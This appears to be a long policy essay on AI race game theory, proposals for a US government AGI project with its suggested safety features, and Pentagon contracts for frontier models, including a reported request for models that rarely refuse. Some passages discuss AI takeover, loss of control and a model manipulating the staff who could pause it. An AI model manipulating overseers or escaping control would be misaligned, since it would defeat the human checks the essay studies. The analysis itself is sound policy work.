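In the middle row, a leader that raised its safety to 0.6 would lose. The follower could win with a safety level just under 0.4, which is worth more to it than the 0.36 it would get from accepting defeat. The teams' abilities and technology are the same in every row, and only their feelings about losing differ.

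### What race framing does to the numbers

Talk of AI as a race that a rival must not win raises e in the model. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that hostility can be high because two states are old enemies, or because the technology would shift power so far that losing would be dangerous. Two bitter enemies developing the next fighter jet will probably not cut many corners, because coming second would do them little harm. Officials who talk about being first in AI tend to invoke both the enemy and how much is at stake.

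Changing who pays for frontier AI could also raise e, the hostility between rivals. A company that comes second can still sell its product, as OpenAI does now, while a defence ministry may see second place as a threat to the country's survival. But this is a guess about attitudes, and a founder facing bankruptcy might hate losing just as much.

Race framing can also make a team think its lead is smaller. If the leader in the middle row came to believe its lead was only 0.1, it would cut its safety to 0.25, and the risk would rise from 50% to 75%.

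Fear of an accident has the opposite effect. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on whether states might agree to halt work on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), allows a disaster to be much worse than defeat. Suppose a government values its own safe win at 1, a rival's win at 0 and a disaster at −4. On the scale that Armstrong and colleagues use, where a disaster is 0 and a win is 1, the rival's win becomes 0.8, so e is only 0.2. With a lead of 0.2, that government would take every precaution. A politician's warning that defeat would be unbearable therefore pushes e up, while a scientist's warning that an accident could kill everyone pushes it down.

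Most governments probably have an e below 1. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which uses a similar model, concedes that states would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by machines. But *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a bigger catastrophe need not make rivals more careful. In its model, rivals race however terrible the shared disaster would be if being first brings a large enough advantage. A government that expected its rival to launch an unsafe system would gain little by waiting, since it would suffer the disaster either way.

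There is little evidence that framing changes real behaviour. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that some scholars think the language of a security race has shaped Chinese AI rules, and cites the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang, who calls China's approach strategically lenient. China also has economic reasons to regulate its own companies lightly. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that one country's racing makes its opponents more likely to race, which would make a declared race partly self-fulfilling.

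### More teams, and secrecy between them

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, capability matters much more than cutting corners. If everyone knows everyone's capability, extra teams always increase the danger. With μ and e both at 1, the average risk is 67% for two teams and 83% for five, because the winner's average lead over the runner-up falls from a third to a sixth.

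The effect of secrecy is less simple. The model covers three cases, in which teams know every team's capability, only their own, or not even their own. The table shows the average risk for two teams, calculated from the model's formulas.

| | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 1, μ = 2 | none | 33% | 42% |
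| e = 0.4, μ = 1 | none | 52% | 35% |
| e = 0.4, μ = 2 | none | 16% | 19% |

In the model, complete ignorance is always safest, because a team that does not know whether it is ahead has little reason to gamble. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when nobody knew how hard AI would be. That assumption is less realistic now that labs can compare their models on shared tests.

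A classified government project that hides its progress is closer to the middle column. This secrecy lowers the risk when ability matters a great deal, as in the second and fourth rows. When progress is hidden, only a weak team takes big risks, and it can win only if its rival is also weak, which rarely happens when abilities vary widely. When progress is public, the danger comes from two teams being close together, which happens more often. But when hostility is mild and cutting corners matters a lot, as in the third row, openness is much safer.

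Secrecy can also reverse the effect of adding teams. With e at 0.5 and μ at 1, going from two secretive teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72%. With μ at 6, it lowers the risk from about 2% to 0.5%, because the winner of a larger field is less likely to be a weak team.

Armstrong and colleagues let the higher score win every time. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck, so that a team with a higher score has only a better chance of winning:

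chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead in score))

The number m, called decisiveness, sets how much a small lead matters. With a lead of 0.2, a team wins 55% of the time if m is 1 and 98% of the time if m is 20. Risk generally rises with m, because skipping a precaution is more tempting when it nearly guarantees victory. A government that wrongly believes progress has become predictable will therefore take more risk than it needs to. Openness is safer at low m, but secrecy can be safer once m is high enough, which is about 6 in the plotted example.

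They illustrate this with real races. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". American planners could not check the claim, thought they were far behind and built quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race with its rivals. These cases fit the model, but there are few of them, and the number of missiles a country builds is weak evidence of how carefully it builds them.

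The Manhattan Project kept taking risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war, as Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge in a note. This counts against the model, in which a leader with no rival close behind should become more careful. The people running a large project evidently have other reasons to hurry.

### The Manhattan Trap

Teams in these models cannot decline to race. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, asked whether two states would choose to race. They accepted the premises of people who want the United States to race China to superintelligence, namely that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and understand this. They argued that the same premises make a race extremely dangerous.

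If superintelligence would let one state overpower all the others, that state's rivals would have reason to attack its project before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways the project could avoid an attack. The rivals might not realise what was at stake, but then they would not be racing. The project might stay secret, but its data centres would be hard to hide. Or the rivals might hold back because they expected to win themselves, but that would require a race so close that nobody could spare time for safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

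A race would also increase the risk of losing control of the system. If progress were gradual, other states could catch up or interfere, so a decisive advantage requires a sudden leap in ability. A sudden leap gives engineers the least time to work out how to control the system. If they did keep control, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own country's courts, legislature and army, ending democracy there even if the race was meant to protect it.

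Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. Their illustrative payoffs for one state are these:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

(Read in the usual way, their own table has the 2 and the 0 the other way round, which would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did. Their text describes the game shown here.)

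If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. Holding back is better whenever p is above one in nine. Inspections can therefore be imperfect, as long as the evidence keeps each state's confidence that the other will hold back above that level. Katzke and Futerman think satellites, auditors and whistleblowers could provide that evidence, though they admit this would be harder if developers could spread training over many small sites.

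The argument depends on valuing a solo win at only 2. If a government thinks winning alone is worth more than mutual restraint, say 12, it will race whatever its rival does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the AI race that way. In its model, each country's security is its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so any country that slows down for safety loses. But that formula has no term for a disaster, which is the point in dispute. *Against racing to AGI* rejects the prisoner's dilemma on similar grounds, arguing that it overrates the prize and underrates the danger.

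Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a case in which a state would race. Suppose the United States thinks building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and holding back a 20% risk that China will build it instead. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, it will build. Roussel and colleagues found another case, in which the leader pauses for fear of a catastrophe and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. Restraint is therefore a reasonable hope if governments take loss of control seriously, and much less so if they don't.

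### How far to trust the assumptions

*Safety's effect on speed.* In the model, every precaution makes a team slower. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *ai arms race* objected that a system has to be safe in some respects to work at all. The US Navy's reactors support this, since a safer reactor makes a better warship. If each unit of safety lowered a team's score by only half a unit, the leader could adopt twice as much safety, and the 80% risk in the first table would fall to 60%. Research that lets teams add safety with less loss of speed therefore helps even if hostility stays the same. But the precautions that make a product reliable may not be the ones that prevent a rare catastrophe.

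*A single contest.* AI labs release one model after another and can watch what their rivals do. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep advancing until they choose to stop, while the risk of disaster rises or stays the same. If each firm can see at once when the other stops, and both know that the other is rational, they stop in time, at a point that can be calculated. If each firm learns too slowly that the other has stopped, they may race until disaster strikes. If each thinks the other is probably a fanatic that will never stop, they always race until disaster strikes.

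*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can pause and restart while safety research advances at a steady rate. Two evenly matched firms do better by keeping pace with safety research than by racing when the yearly risk from racing exceeds the extra profit growth it brings. If racing raises profits by 20% a year and keeping pace raises them by 10%, that risk has to exceed 10% a year. Even then, racing can remain an equilibrium, because neither firm wants to be the only one to slow down. Keeping pace is also harder if firms can hide the abilities of unreleased models, because in a race that lasts for years, secrecy stops rivals from rewarding each other's restraint. A model of a single contest leaves out this effect. A classified state project would hide more than a commercial lab does.

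*No agreements.* Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams could merge, share discoveries or agree to be careful, and warned that secrecy would make agreement harder. *The IAEA Solution* describes a self-enforcing pact in which the laggard gives up a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the prize is large, the pact works only for some sizes of the gap between them. *Safety Not Guaranteed* questions whether a bigger lead is always safer. In that model, a capable and very hostile laggard cuts corners because it is behind, so the risk falls if it catches up.

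The teams in the model know and choose their exact probability of disaster, which nobody can do for a frontier model. Roussel and colleagues put the risk of racing at 15%, based on surveys of researchers with widely differing results. A team that believed its safety was 0.5 when it was really 0.3 would face a 70% risk of disaster while preparing for 50%. The more a team overrated its precautions, the faster it would think it could safely go.

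Knowing the risk may not be enough to make rivals act safely either. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) paired 338 people to play a race of at least five rounds. A safe move took a player one step forward, and an unsafe move took them one and a half steps but raised their chance of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players facing 90% chose unsafe moves about as often as those facing 60%, and players' general appetite for risk did not predict their choices.

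The opponent's last move predicted players' choices better. In the fullest analysis, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe reply by about 80%. Players who fell behind also took more risks. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had found nothing, so another experiment needs to confirm them. In the game, a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI disaster might hurt everyone.

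## Proposals for a single government AI project

Since 2024 several American writers and one official commission have proposed that the United States gather its leading AI work into a single national project, usually with the Manhattan Project as the model. The usual aim is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that equals or surpasses people at every kind of mental work, before China does. Some opponents think nobody could control such a system, and others think officials would run the project badly. A smaller group wants the state to own the labs but run them in the open.

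### The case for a project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a single government project in *The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, once AI had done something frightening, such as hacking critical systems on its own. He thought the labs would merge, more or less voluntarily, into a joint venture with cloud companies and the government, and would deal with the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. The military would not have to employ the researchers directly. Congress would pay trillions of dollars for chips and power.

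He worried most about theft, because he thought no private company could keep a model's weights from a determined Chinese intelligence service. He proposed that the few hundred core researchers work in a SCIF, a sealed facility for handling secrets, under heavy vetting, constant monitoring and limits on their freedom to leave. He also feared that the head of a company with superintelligence could overthrow the government. He argued that courts, legislatures and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, while the labs' own governance failed the first time it was tested.

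Aschenbrenner argued that a lab that wanted three months to investigate a worrying test result would have to trust its competitors to wait, whereas a merged project could decide to use part of its lead for the investigation. He admitted he was not confident that a government project would make such decisions well.

The restraints Aschenbrenner relied on work only when judges, legislators and officers know what is happening. He noted that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, and suggested that the Senate should confirm the new project's senior officials. Confirmation would let senators judge those officials at the start, but it would not keep the Senate informed of the project's work afterwards.

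The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI its top recommendation in November 2024, as MeriTalk reported. It wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a Pentagon "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill the project's orders before any others. These measures would all speed up the project. In its recommendation, the commission set no safety conditions and did not say who would oversee the work.

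The evidence for a Chinese race to AGI was thin. The journalist Garrison Lovely found in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that the 793-page report by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission mentioned AGI only in its recommendations and gave no evidence that China was racing to build it. The commission's working paper *Two Loops* (2026) describes a different Chinese strategy, in which companies release open models, use them across manufacturing and collect the resulting data. It warns that this could give China an advantage even if American controls on computing power succeed. Reaching AGI first might do little to prevent that. The commission's 2025 advice on the technology race went into a classified annex, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*, so the public cannot tell whether its evidence has improved.

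### Control and sabotage

Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning think tank, called the commission's proposal a "suicide race". In *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024), he argued that a system better than people at all mental work would also be better at AI research, and so could improve itself very quickly. He argued that winning the race would not give a country power over such a system, because nobody knows how to control one. He recommended that the United States build specialised AI tools for industry, science and defence instead.

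Tegmark overstated expert agreement when he claimed that leading experts agree nobody can control AGI. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) found little scientific consensus on how hard alignment is, and quoted Anthropic's view that it could be anywhere from very easy to impossible. Aschenbrenner thought a sufficient lead would allow time to solve the problem. If the solution takes decades, a lead of a year or two will not help, and Tegmark is right that the race has no winner.

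Rivals might stop a country from finishing its AI, even if the country could control it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang objected that a Manhattan Project for AI assumes rivals would accept permanent inferiority, or a global disaster, without trying to stop it. They expected rivals to sabotage the project, and called the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A rival might begin with spying, then covertly interfere with training, then launch cyberattacks on power stations or cooling systems, and finally bomb the data centres. Because each state would know that the others could do this, none would make an open bid for dominance.

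To make this stand-off more stable, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed that states tell each other which actions would provoke which responses, build large data centres far from cities and allow some inspection. They also wanted to keep advanced chips and model weights from terrorists, and to make more chips in the United States. Unlike Katzke and Futerman, who cited the danger of attack as a reason for mutual restraint, they made the threat of attack part of the policy.

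Sabotage may only delay a determined state. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein's government expanded its nuclear weapons work and hid it better. AI development may be easier to hide than nuclear work if developers can spread training over many sites, and a stolen copy of the weights would survive the loss of a data centre. Deterrence also requires a rival to know roughly how far a project has got. A rival that has to guess may attack a project that was years from success, or wait too long. Classification protects a project from theft, but by hiding its progress it can also make a pre-emptive attack more likely.

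### One project or several

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought, compares one project with several. It concludes that a single project would probably do more harm than good, though with great uncertainty.

A merger would remove some of the pressure to race, because American companies would no longer fear each other. But teams inside the project could still compete, and regulation might slow the companies without a merger. A merger would also end most of the ways that competition can help safety. Rival labs examine each other's models, publish safety research to look responsible, and sell to customers who want reliable products.

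The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Combining American chips might speed up the American project and lengthen its lead, which it could use to pause at the most dangerous stage. But a large project would be more bureaucratic, and China might merge its own labs or blockade Taiwan to cut off the chip supply. A project that politicians had set up to beat China would also be hard to pause. In the race model, a longer lead brings no extra safety if hostility grows in proportion.

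Forethought worried most about concentration of power. With several labs, experts at one could recognise and expose wrongdoing at another, and each lab has to sell good models to keep its customers. A single project could keep its best systems for itself. It would also work closely with the president, leaving fewer independent institutions. Someone inside might secretly train the models to serve one person or faction, and no outside lab would have the expertise to notice. Laws could require the project to share its models and submit to checks, but Forethought doubted that such a powerful project would have to obey them.

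A single project would have fewer systems to secure and more help from the government, but it would also be a more valuable target, and attackers would probably start earlier and try harder. Forethought considered a merger more likely to keep model weights from criminals and small states than from China, which has the most skill and the strongest motive. The government could also impose strict security on several separate companies.

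This judgement depends partly on the chance of AI taking over, which Forethought's researchers put below 10%, lower than many others do. Someone who thought loss of control much more likely would care more about a project's ability to pause, and might accept more concentrated power to get it. Forethought also suggested two compromises. A central project could do only the initial training and safety testing, then let several companies adapt and sell slightly weaker models. Or the companies could remain separate, but need a central body's permission to train a much more capable model.

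Forethought disagreed with Aschenbrenner's claim that a merger was inevitable, partly because of revenue. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, a second developer can take half the market and still cover its costs. That argument would fail if commercial revenue fell below that level. The market might then support only one developer, or none, and the state could end up with a single project because it was the only funder left.

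### Seven safety features, and whether they survive classification

Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed specialists in AI safety and governance about how to make a centralised government AGI project less dangerous, but took no position on whether the government should start one. She set out three priorities, though she wrote that there were four: the project should keep assessing how hard alignment is, keep the option of abandoning the race, and plan from the start for what it would do with AGI, including how to avoid provoking a war. She also proposed seven safety features, which would have to work mostly among people with security clearances if the project were classified.

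**Information escalation.** Technical teams would report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability, and whenever effective computing power (which accounts for better algorithms) grew by a set factor. OpenAI's threshold was a doubling. Urgent warnings would travel through something like CRITIC, the channel that American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. Such a channel would suit classified work, because CRITIC already carries secrets. Staff could dispute a technical decision before a panel, with a representative speaking for them to keep them anonymous. Anonymity would be difficult in a small compartmentalised team, where colleagues could probably guess who had complained.

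**Pause protocols.** Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by telling a duty officer, who would have no contact with the model in case it learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior staff. Toyota similarly lets any assembly-line worker stop production. The protocol could still operate in a secret project, but compartmentalisation would weaken it, since people can only stop a danger they recognise. A security officer might also suspect that someone who halted a national priority was a saboteur. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledged that risk and offered a weaker version, in which staff request a pause and a separate team quickly reviews the request.

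The project would also stop at fixed checkpoints, such as before training, before using a model internally and before giving it new permissions. At each one, the developers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is acceptably safe. Similarly, American nuclear regulators expect reactor designers to show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. Because developers may be unable to make such a case for very advanced models, Hastings-Woodhouse concluded that pauses would probably be necessary. But a government that had paid trillions to be first would be tempted to accept a weak safety case.

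**Board oversight.** Congress would give a civilian board of technical experts the power to decide whether the project could train a larger model or use one for research. One precedent is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress created in the late 1980s to oversee the nuclear weapons factories. It has up to five members, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms, with no more than three from one party. It has access to secret sites, so classification need not prevent independent oversight. The Department of Energy must respond to its recommendations but can reject them, whereas the AI board's decisions would be binding.

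Finding members for the board would be harder, because most AI experts with government clearances would probably already be working on the project. In a survey of 111 AI experts, most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk, and those who had were more worried. A board chosen for its knowledge of those risks would therefore lean towards caution, and the project's leaders could accuse it of bias.

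**Audit and risk monitoring.** Auditors would check whether staff followed the safety rules and whether the rules worked. A separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint, but would not have to decide whether the risk was worth taking. Both could work in secret, although outsiders would struggle to judge their independence. The Pentagon's inspector general already sends Congress a report twice a year, which the Pentagon must publish within 60 days except for parts that would endanger national security. In an AGI project, that exception could cover nearly everything of interest.

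**A geopolitics division** would track China's progress and prepare for crises such as stolen weights, a threat of war or an attempt by insiders to seize power. Hastings-Woodhouse wanted it kept apart from the people building AGI, who might exaggerate the threat to justify going faster. Classification would give its analysts better intelligence but stop outside experts from correcting them. After the Chinese lab DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, alarmed commentators called it a new Sputnik. Later analysis of public information suggested that the model's performance was predictable from existing trends.

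A verification project would develop ways to check that countries were keeping an agreement to limit AI, for example by building controls into chips. One estimate was that a convincing prototype would take about 18 months of work. Hastings-Woodhouse proposed doing this work outside the main project, possibly at a national laboratory, with looser security rules. It would benefit from openness, because China would not trust an American device that Chinese engineers could not examine. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested methods of measuring each other's underground nuclear explosions, while both were still building weapons.

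**A plan for automated research.** Future models may do much of the work of AI research. The project would limit what they could do alone and how much they could speed up the work, and would list the safety problems they should work on. If AI made research 30 times faster, people might need to spend 30 times as many hours reviewing it. A team of 20 reviewers would then have to grow to 600, all with security clearances, or the project would have to slow down. Classification makes this feature harder than the others because it limits the supply of reviewers.

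### Ownership and secrecy

Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, argued against secrecy in *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He wrote that under secrecy only a small group inside the developer would work on alignment, and outside scientists could not check their methods or suggest better ones. The few people in charge could also gain enormous power before the public knew that AGI existed. His argument applies to a private company as much as to a government.

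The usual objection to openness is that it helps rivals and criminals, though this depends largely on what a developer reveals. In 2024 Kokotajlo and the policy writer Dean Ball proposed that labs protect whistleblowers and disclose their models' new abilities, the rules they train the models to follow, and their safety cases. A lab could do all of this without releasing its model weights.

Nick Bostrom, one of the philosophers behind the race model, wanted to keep AGI in private hands and make it more open. His *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) described one or more listed companies whose shares people and governments around the world could buy. A single foreign country might own up to about 20%. The host government could still regulate the company, vet its staff or halt development. But it would promise not to seize the company, and the company could make seizure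 harder by spreading its data centres across several countries. Foreign governments might also hold digital keys, and the data centres would stop if enough of these governments withdrew consent.

Bostrom argued that a company open to investors worldwide would be fairer than a national project. On the Gini scale, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means one person owns everything, he estimated global share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92. Because Americans are 4.2% of the world's population, a project that served every American equally and nobody else would score 0.96. Both arrangements are very unequal and the difference between them is small, though taxes on the company's profits would widen it. He also expected more transparency, because the company would operate under ordinary corporate law rather than under the security services. Listing on a stock exchange brings disclosure, as Anthropic's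 prospectus later showed, though Bostrom noted that companies often stay private to avoid it.

Bostrom thought that foreign investors would have less reason to race or sabotage. The effect could be modest. If owning a fifth of the winner made defeat a fifth less bad, hostility in the race model would fall from 1 to 0.8, and a leader with a lead of 0.2 would raise its safety from 0.2 to only 0.25. Bostrom accepted that China would still want its own project, especially since the United States might refuse to export the best models. His plan would also let the government protect a single company by blocking its competitors, which would bring back much of the concentration of power that worried Forethought.

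A middle course is a project shared by several countries. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies, starting with a pilot. States that wanted advanced chips would have to accept international safety inspections. Belfield thought a joint project would be more legitimate and less open to misuse than a national or purely commercial one. The governments could monitor each other, but each would also add people who might leak or steal the model.

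The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders proposed state ownership without secrecy in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). They argued that the labs might never make lasting profits, because each model loses its value within months and free models from competitors are only a few months behind. In their view, the government should take over the labs if investors gave up on them. Public research agencies would develop the models under congressional oversight, and regulated utilities would run the data centres. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI labs.

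Investors have not given up, as Anthropic's record listing showed three months later. But the plan shows how much the effect of state funding depends on its purpose. The proposed agencies would drop the goal of AGI, run fewer duplicate training programmes and weigh the cost of each against its public benefit. That would remove much of the domestic pressure to race. The agencies would also pay civil-service salaries, so some of the best safety researchers might leave.

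| | Mostly secret | Mostly open |
|---|---|---|
| Private owners | Aschenbrenner's merged labs, if they remain defence contractors | Bostrom's listed company |
| State owner | The Manhattan Project | Schneier and Sanders' public agencies |

A public lab would still need to keep some secrets. If it released the weights of a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos, criminals would get them too. But it could keep the weights secret and publish its test results, much as the US Navy publishes radiation data and keeps its reactor designs classified.

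In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argued that the state should take the labs without paying, because a few rich men should not control what he considers a weapon of mass destruction. He attacked a bill drafted by Anthropic that, by his account, would let regulators block a model only if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion of damage. He proposed using the Defense Production Act to seize the labs, but the act's power to requisition property lapsed in 1953, and the Constitution requires compensation when the government takes property. Hastings-Woodhouse pointed out that a president might instead use the act to claim so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model, though whether the act allows this is disputed. Ackerman also objects to AI becoming part of the security state, yet a seizure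 under a defence law could easily put the labs under the Pentagon.

Partial ownership has more political support. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the public own half of each large AI company, and officials in the Trump administration have discussed shares or profit-sharing with OpenAI and Anthropic. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) considers such stakes as a way to spread the wealth that AI creates. The safety risk is that a government with a large stake would lose money whenever its regulators delayed a release. The Atomic Energy Commission faced a similar conflict because it had to both promote and regulate the nuclear industry.

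Adam Thierer rejected all of these plans in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the free-market R Street Institute. He called outright ownership "hard" nationalisation and government stakes "soft", and argued that both would replace competition with political decisions about which companies and technical approaches deserve support. This would slow innovation, which Tegmark might welcome. But officials who backed a single technical approach could also shut out safer alternatives, which should worry both sides. Thierer preferred broad taxes and general regulations, which could restrain profitable labs but would not keep a lab open after its investors left.

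## What the Pentagon asks of AI models and how it checks them

The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War) already buys frontier models from private labs. Its orders and contracts show how a military customer's requirements differ from an office customer's. In October 2026 a congressional watchdog reported on how well the Pentagon checks the AI it uses.

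### The January 2026 strategy

In a 9 January memo, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senior leaders to build an "AI-first" force. He called military AI a race in which "speed wins" and told them to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Hegseth did not define alignment. If he meant what AI researchers mean, he was telling his staff to use models that may not do what their operators intend. He may instead have meant agreement between offices. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* quotes a speech he gave at SpaceX the same month, in which he complained of "staffing and committee cycles" that last months or years, then made nearly the same comparison. His instruction weakens safety checks under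 the second reading too, because the offices that have to agree include the ones that test.

The memo's orders are clearer. New models must reach military users within 30 days of public release, and officials must make this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. A lab's pre-release tests reveal little about how a model will behave when helping a targeting team, so the Pentagon would have to find that out within the 30 days. It could start earlier if the lab had joined the voluntary scheme that gives the government access before release.

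A "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute, including the Pentagon's own responsible-AI guidance. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the "blockers" he wanted to remove, but he could have meant either fewer tests or faster ones.

The memo also changes what officials are rewarded for. Project leaders must report how quickly they deploy AI, and future funding depends mainly on how much people use a system and how much it helps their mission. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review. The memo sets no separate measure of errors or accidents, although a system that often failed would presumably score badly on helping the mission.

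Hegseth gave the Pentagon 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He wanted models free of supplier policies that might limit lawful military applications. Under such a clause, a supplier cannot forbid a use just because it thinks the model is too unreliable. The remaining limits are the law, which government lawyers usually interpret first, and the model's own refusals.

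The memo could also weaken refusals. It bans models with "ideological 'tuning'" that makes their answers less truthful, and orders a benchmark for "model objectivity" within 90 days. Truthfulness makes a model safer, but labs use similar training to shape a model's political tone and to teach it to refuse dangerous requests. A cautious supplier might drop some refusals to avoid accusations of ideology.

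The tasks also differ from office work. One of the seven priority projects, Agent Network, will use AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) for work from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Another, Ender's Foundry, will build faster simulations of combat against enemies that use AI. A third will give the latest models to three million military and civilian staff.

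Some of the orders could improve safety. Each priority project has a single accountable leader, and operators are supposed to give feedback within days, so people may find faults sooner. Contractors must build systems with interchangeable parts, which would help the Pentagon replace a faulty model, but also a supplier that objected to a use of its model.

### Agreements for classified networks

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX and Reflection, a newer lab, to run their AI on its classified networks. It added Oracle a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The networks are at Impact Levels 6 and 7, which handle secret and more sensitive material. The stated purposes were to combine data, improve decisions in combat and give commanders a better picture of events, according to Washington Technology's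 *Pentagon makes agreements with 8 companies to add AI to classified networks* (2026).

The Pentagon said the systems were for "lawful operational use", according to DW, and Oracle (2026) described its deal in similar terms. Anthropic was not included because of a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on use, and that dispute is now in court.

Competition between suppliers weakened their ability to set limits, because the Pentagon loses little when one of many refuses. In February, *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that Google and xAI had accepted the "all lawful uses" clause and even removed some restrictions from their models. OpenAI also accepted the clause, after months of debate about whether its staff would tolerate it, but offered the military the same ChatGPT as everyone else, with its usual refusals. Some OpenAI employees supported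 the deal because they did not want to give xAI's Grok an advantage.

OpenAI made a further deal for classified work at the end of February, hours after its chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly backed Anthropic's stand. OpenAI claimed to have won the limits on surveillance of US citizens and on lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon had refused Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). After criticism, OpenAI negotiated stricter terms and published a clause on its website that prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring of U.S. persons or nationals", including with personal data bought from companies.

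The word "deliberate" leaves room for the military to collect information about Americans while watching someone else. Glover (2026) reported in *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* that critics also asked whether the promised protections would hold up under existing laws and policies. If a limit depends on Pentagon policy, the Pentagon can change it by rewriting that policy. The Intercept (2026) complained in March that OpenAI had released only fragments of the contract, so nobody outside could verify OpenAI's claims. If the models run on classified networks, outsiders cannot check how the military uses them either.

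### The request for fewer refusals

*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a version of its technology with "minimal refusal rates". The request was in an amendment to a 2025 prototype contract worth up to $200 million over two years. The Intercept published the contract documents in September 2026 after obtaining them through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology.

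OpenAI said it had never agreed to the clause. Its spokesman called the document an early Pentagon draft and said the company had rejected that language. There is some evidence against this account. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the documents was marked as a draft. A separate document that both sides signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI accepted an amendment with the same number. A government lawyer confirmed that the clause was in the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. But drafts and final versions can carry the same number, and the documents are heavily redacted.

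In both accounts, the Pentagon asked. It remains unproven whether OpenAI gave it what it wanted. Albergotti described a deployment of ordinary ChatGPT, which suggests that OpenAI did not, at least in that case.

The request can have a legitimate purpose. A model trained for the public may refuse to explain how an explosive works or how to plan an ambush, and a soldier can have good reasons to ask about both. But once a lab removes a refusal, the model will also answer a soldier with bad reasons or an intruder who has broken into the network. Preventing misuse would then depend on human supervision.

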